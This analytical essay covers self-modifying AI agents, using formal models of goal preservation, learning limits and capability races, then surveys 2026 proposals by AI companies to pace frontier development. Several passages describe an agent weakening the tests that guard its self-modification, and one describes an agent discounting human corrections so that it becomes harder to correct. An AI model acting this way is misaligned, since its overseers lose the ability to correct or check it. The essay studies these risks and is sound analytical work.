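The first mathematical work on self-modification studied agents that make no mistakes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) showed that under some common assumptions, an agent able to change its utility function will choose not to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) proved a similar result for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge the future by their present goal. For example, an agent that wants paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if it wanted staples instead, so it keeps its goal.

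Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied how self-modification affects a slightly imperfect agent. If the agent has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too high a discount rate, being able to modify itself doesn't make the worst case any worse, because the agent never makes a change it judges to be bad. But if a self-modifying agent sometimes chooses an action that isn't quite the best, the loss can grow exponentially.

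Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 unit of utility in each step and has a discount factor of γ, so each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. Its whole future is then worth at most 1/(1 − γ). If its choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, measured at the start, then the value it can expect to lose from step t onwards is at most:

ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup> or 1/(1 − γ), whichever is smaller

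With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the future is worth at most 10 units. If the agent's margin of error ε is 0.1, it could lose 1 per cent of that value at the start, a tenth by step 23, and all of it by step 45. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts distant losses heavily. A modification that makes the agent useless from step 45 onwards destroys 10 units of value as measured at that step, but less than 0.1 as measured at the first step, which is within the margin of error.

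This much deterioration is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The result gives an impatient agent little reason to avoid self-modification, because it never loses more than ε by its own discounted standards. But the people who built it may care much more about the distant future, especially if they introduced discounting only to make the calculations easier. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself.

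### Getting better while learning less

An agent can also keep its goal but damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that change how they learn whenever the evidence they have suggests the change helps. In one of their examples, an agent uses a polynomial to classify points on a line, answering yes where the polynomial is positive and no where it is negative. A polynomial of degree 1 can divide the line only once, but one of degree 19 can match any answers for 20 points, even random ones, so a perfect match on 20 examples is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

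An agent that raises the degree whenever that improves the fit may end up unable to learn reliably from the data it has, even though each change looks like progress. Wang and colleagues proved that a guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples, wherever they come from, still holds after self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the rules the agent could ever reach. The guarantee covers even the worst possible data. As they acknowledge, large neural networks often learn well without it, so an agent that exceeds the limit won't necessarily fail.

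The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it reduces errors on separate data by a set margin, after allowing for chance, and keeps flexibility below a cap that depends on how much data the agent has. Together, these tests also limit how many changes the agent can make. If it starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best rule under the cap has 10 per cent, and each change must remove at least 2 points, the agent can make at most ten changes. More data could justify a higher cap and allow further improvement. But an agent that wants to keep improving may have a reason to weaken the tests, so they need protection from the agent.

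In a follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives the corrections less weight. It keeps getting better at its task, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Their only experimental evidence is a small study with synthetic data. They argue that an agent could have an incentive to change itself like this if corrections interfere with its goal. An agent worried about losing its goal may therefore be able to make itself harder for people to correct and then carry on improving, instead of giving up self-improvement.

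## Do rivals keep an agent improving after its own needs are met?

An agent that only has to translate one cookbook can stop improving itself once it translates well enough. But suppose two agents are competing for the job, and the publisher is more likely to choose the more capable one. Then an agent that can translate the cookbook well enough may still not be capable enough to win the job.

Competition matters only if the agent cares who does the work. An agent that wants the cookbook translated and doesn't mind by whom loses nothing if its rival gets the job. The prize in a contest is therefore how much more the agent values winning than seeing the rival win.

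### A contest for one prize

Economists often study rivalry with a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two agents compete for a prize worth V to each of them, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total capability. Neither gets back what it spent. Suppose first that capability equals spending. If one agent spends x and its rival spends y, the first agent's expected gain is:

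V × x/(x + y) − x

If an agent spends x and its rival spends y on a contest worth V to the winner, one more unit of spending raises the agent's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)<sup>2</sup>. It should therefore keep spending until V × y/(x + y)<sup>2</sup> falls to 1. Both agents face the same choice, so they spend the same amount. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each agent spends V/4.

If the prize is worth 100 days of work, each agent spends 25 days improving itself. Each has an even chance of winning, as it would if the publisher had tossed a coin, but its expected gain is 25 days instead of 50. The length of the cookbook doesn't affect how long each agent spends on improvement. If the prize doubles in value, each spends 50 days, even if it could already translate the book in an afternoon.

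Capability may rise more slowly than spending because ideas get harder to find. Suppose it rises as spending to the power θ, with θ below 1. If θ is 0.5, an agent has to spend four times as much to become twice as capable. In general, a 1 per cent increase in spending raises capability by only θ per cent. The last unit of spending is therefore θ times as useful as it would be if capability rose in proportion to spending, and each agent spends θV/4 instead of V/4.

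If research doesn't speed itself up, θ equals the returns ratio r. The table uses some of the earlier estimates of r and a prize of 100. The formula also works for θ between 1 and 2.

| Source of the estimate | θ | Each agent spends | Both together | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 0.14 | 3.5 | 7 | 46.5 |
| US economy | 0.3 | 7.5 | 15 | 42.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 21 | 42 | 29 |
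| AI for computer vision | 1.26 | 32 | 63 | 19 |
| AI language models | 1.89 | 47 | 95 | 3 |

When new ideas are harder to find, rivals still race to improve, but less intensely, and both end up better off. The race does the most damage where research brings the highest returns. At the returns estimated for language models, the rivals use up nearly all of the prize's value competing for it.

Adding rivals increases total spending. When θ is 1, four equal agents spend about 19 each, or 75 in total. A single agent spends nothing on the contest, much as Bostrom's superintelligence without rivals might leave useful technologies undeveloped.

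One prize justifies only a limited amount of improvement, so the drive still ends after a single contest. It can last if there is a new prize every year and last year's improvements have gone out of date. Each of two equal agents then wins V/2 a year on average and puts θV/4 into improvement. That is a share θ/2 of its winnings, or 50 per cent if θ is 1 and 15 per cent if θ is 0.3. The share doesn't fall as the agents become more capable, because only the ratio between their capabilities affects who wins.

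### When one side is far ahead

An agent's best response depends on how capable its rival is. The table again uses a prize of 100, with θ at 1 and agent B starting with no capability. Agent A's capability can come from a head start, new spending or both.

| A's capability | B's best spending | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 22% |
| 10 | 22 | 32% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 21 | 71% |
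| 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

If A has a head start of 10, it should spend another 15 to reach 25, while B spends the full 25. With a head start of 25 or more, A should spend nothing. B still has reason to spend at any head start below 100, but at 100 neither has any reason to improve. So as the head start grows, the leader loses its drive to improve before its rival does. In a longer race, though, a leader that stopped would have to start again once its rival got close.

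If one agent instead gets nine times as much capability as its rival from each unit it spends, each agent spends only 9 units, and the stronger one wins 90 per cent of the time. Agents spend more when they are closely matched. A close race can also push an agent into improvements it would otherwise avoid for fear that its successor would have different goals, because staying the same may mean losing the prize.

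### Agreeing to improve less

Both agents would gain from a binding agreement to spend less. If each spends only 5, each still has an even chance of winning 100 and can expect to gain 45 instead of 25. But if one agent could break the agreement in secret, it would do best to spend about 17. It would then win 78 per cent of the time and could expect to gain 60.

A penalty can prevent this if, on average, it outweighs the extra 15. If inspectors catch every cheat, a penalty slightly above 15 is enough. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 150, which is more than the prize.

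Rivals that compete every year may not need an outside enforcer for their agreement. Suppose any cheating ends the agreement for good. A cheat gains 15 once and then loses 20 in every later year, so keeping the agreement is better for any agent that values next year at least 43 per cent as much as this one. This works only if the other side notices the cheating and there is another contest. If the first victory gives the winner a permanent advantage, the loser can't retaliate.

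### The race between AI companies

For now, it is mostly people at AI companies who decide how much to spend on improving AI. The model roughly fits their situation. A company gets a share of the market instead of a chance to win all of it, but the calculation is the same if the company cares about its average profit.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' money that Anthropic is currently winning, and notes that the company has put its potential market at $30 trillion. If winning were worth 1 per cent of that, each of two equal rivals would spend $75 billion at θ = 1 and $22.5 billion at θ = 0.3, even if their customers were already satisfied with the AI they had.

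Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called in September for slower progress. He worried that AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer by helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

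His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which he expects to be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. In the model, a company that takes this step alone loses little, because it doesn't have to spend less on improvement. The step also makes later agreements easier to enforce, because evaluators can catch companies that break them.

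Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why Anthropic keeps building advanced AI. He thinks a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

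Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing for the lead itself. He considers its safety standards far too low to justify racing, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place.

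*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes a harsher accusation. It says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to win over investors. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort and released the statement in November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress. People with such different views may all distrust Anthropic without agreeing that AI development should slow down.

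The contest model supports Mowshowitz's objection when companies are holding back. B's best response is to spend 17 if A's capability is 5, but 25 if it is 25. A leader would discourage its rivals only by getting much further ahead. OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year, so the company doesn't seem to be giving up. But the model leaves out the copying of safety practices, so we can't use it to judge whether Anthropic's presence does more harm than good.

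The race between countries may be less close. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power. If so, they should be able to slow down somewhat without losing, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But fear of a rival's victory also makes winning more valuable. If two rivals each value winning at 100 and consider the other's victory a further loss of 100, V is 200 for both, and each spends twice as much.

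### Limits for everyone

In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits of their own. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for common limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He also published OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

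On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure.

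They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But they didn't specify in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the model, an agreement without checks or penalties leaves each side with the same reason to cheat as before.

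Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve for loss, the logarithm of perplexity. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes them.

A limit on loss could stop the weaker of two models first, because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model but scores lower on Anthropic's index of capability (137 versus 149).

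Loss is also easy to game. With almost no effort, a company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief, so outsiders can't directly compare the numbers. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might deter such tricks. Without it, the chance of catching a cheat could be so close to zero that no realistic penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

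Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce AI that departs from its makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The size of this effect depends on how easily reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. Suppose two companies would each spend 25 on improvement, and an agreement limits pretraining to 5. If the two kinds of training are perfect substitutes, each company spends the other 20 on reinforcement learning, and the race is as intense as before. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, spending on reinforcement learning stays the same, so the agreement reduces total spending. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic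 also worries that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last concerns how fast capability grows, while a limit on perplexity concerns its level. Amodei's legislative proposals likewise include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

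Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a more direct limit on the drive to self-improve, a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could still use the rest of their chips for safety research and for serving customers. Westover and Sheffield expect companies to relabel their work to evade the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as improvement than miss real improvement. The most robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave less computing power for safety.
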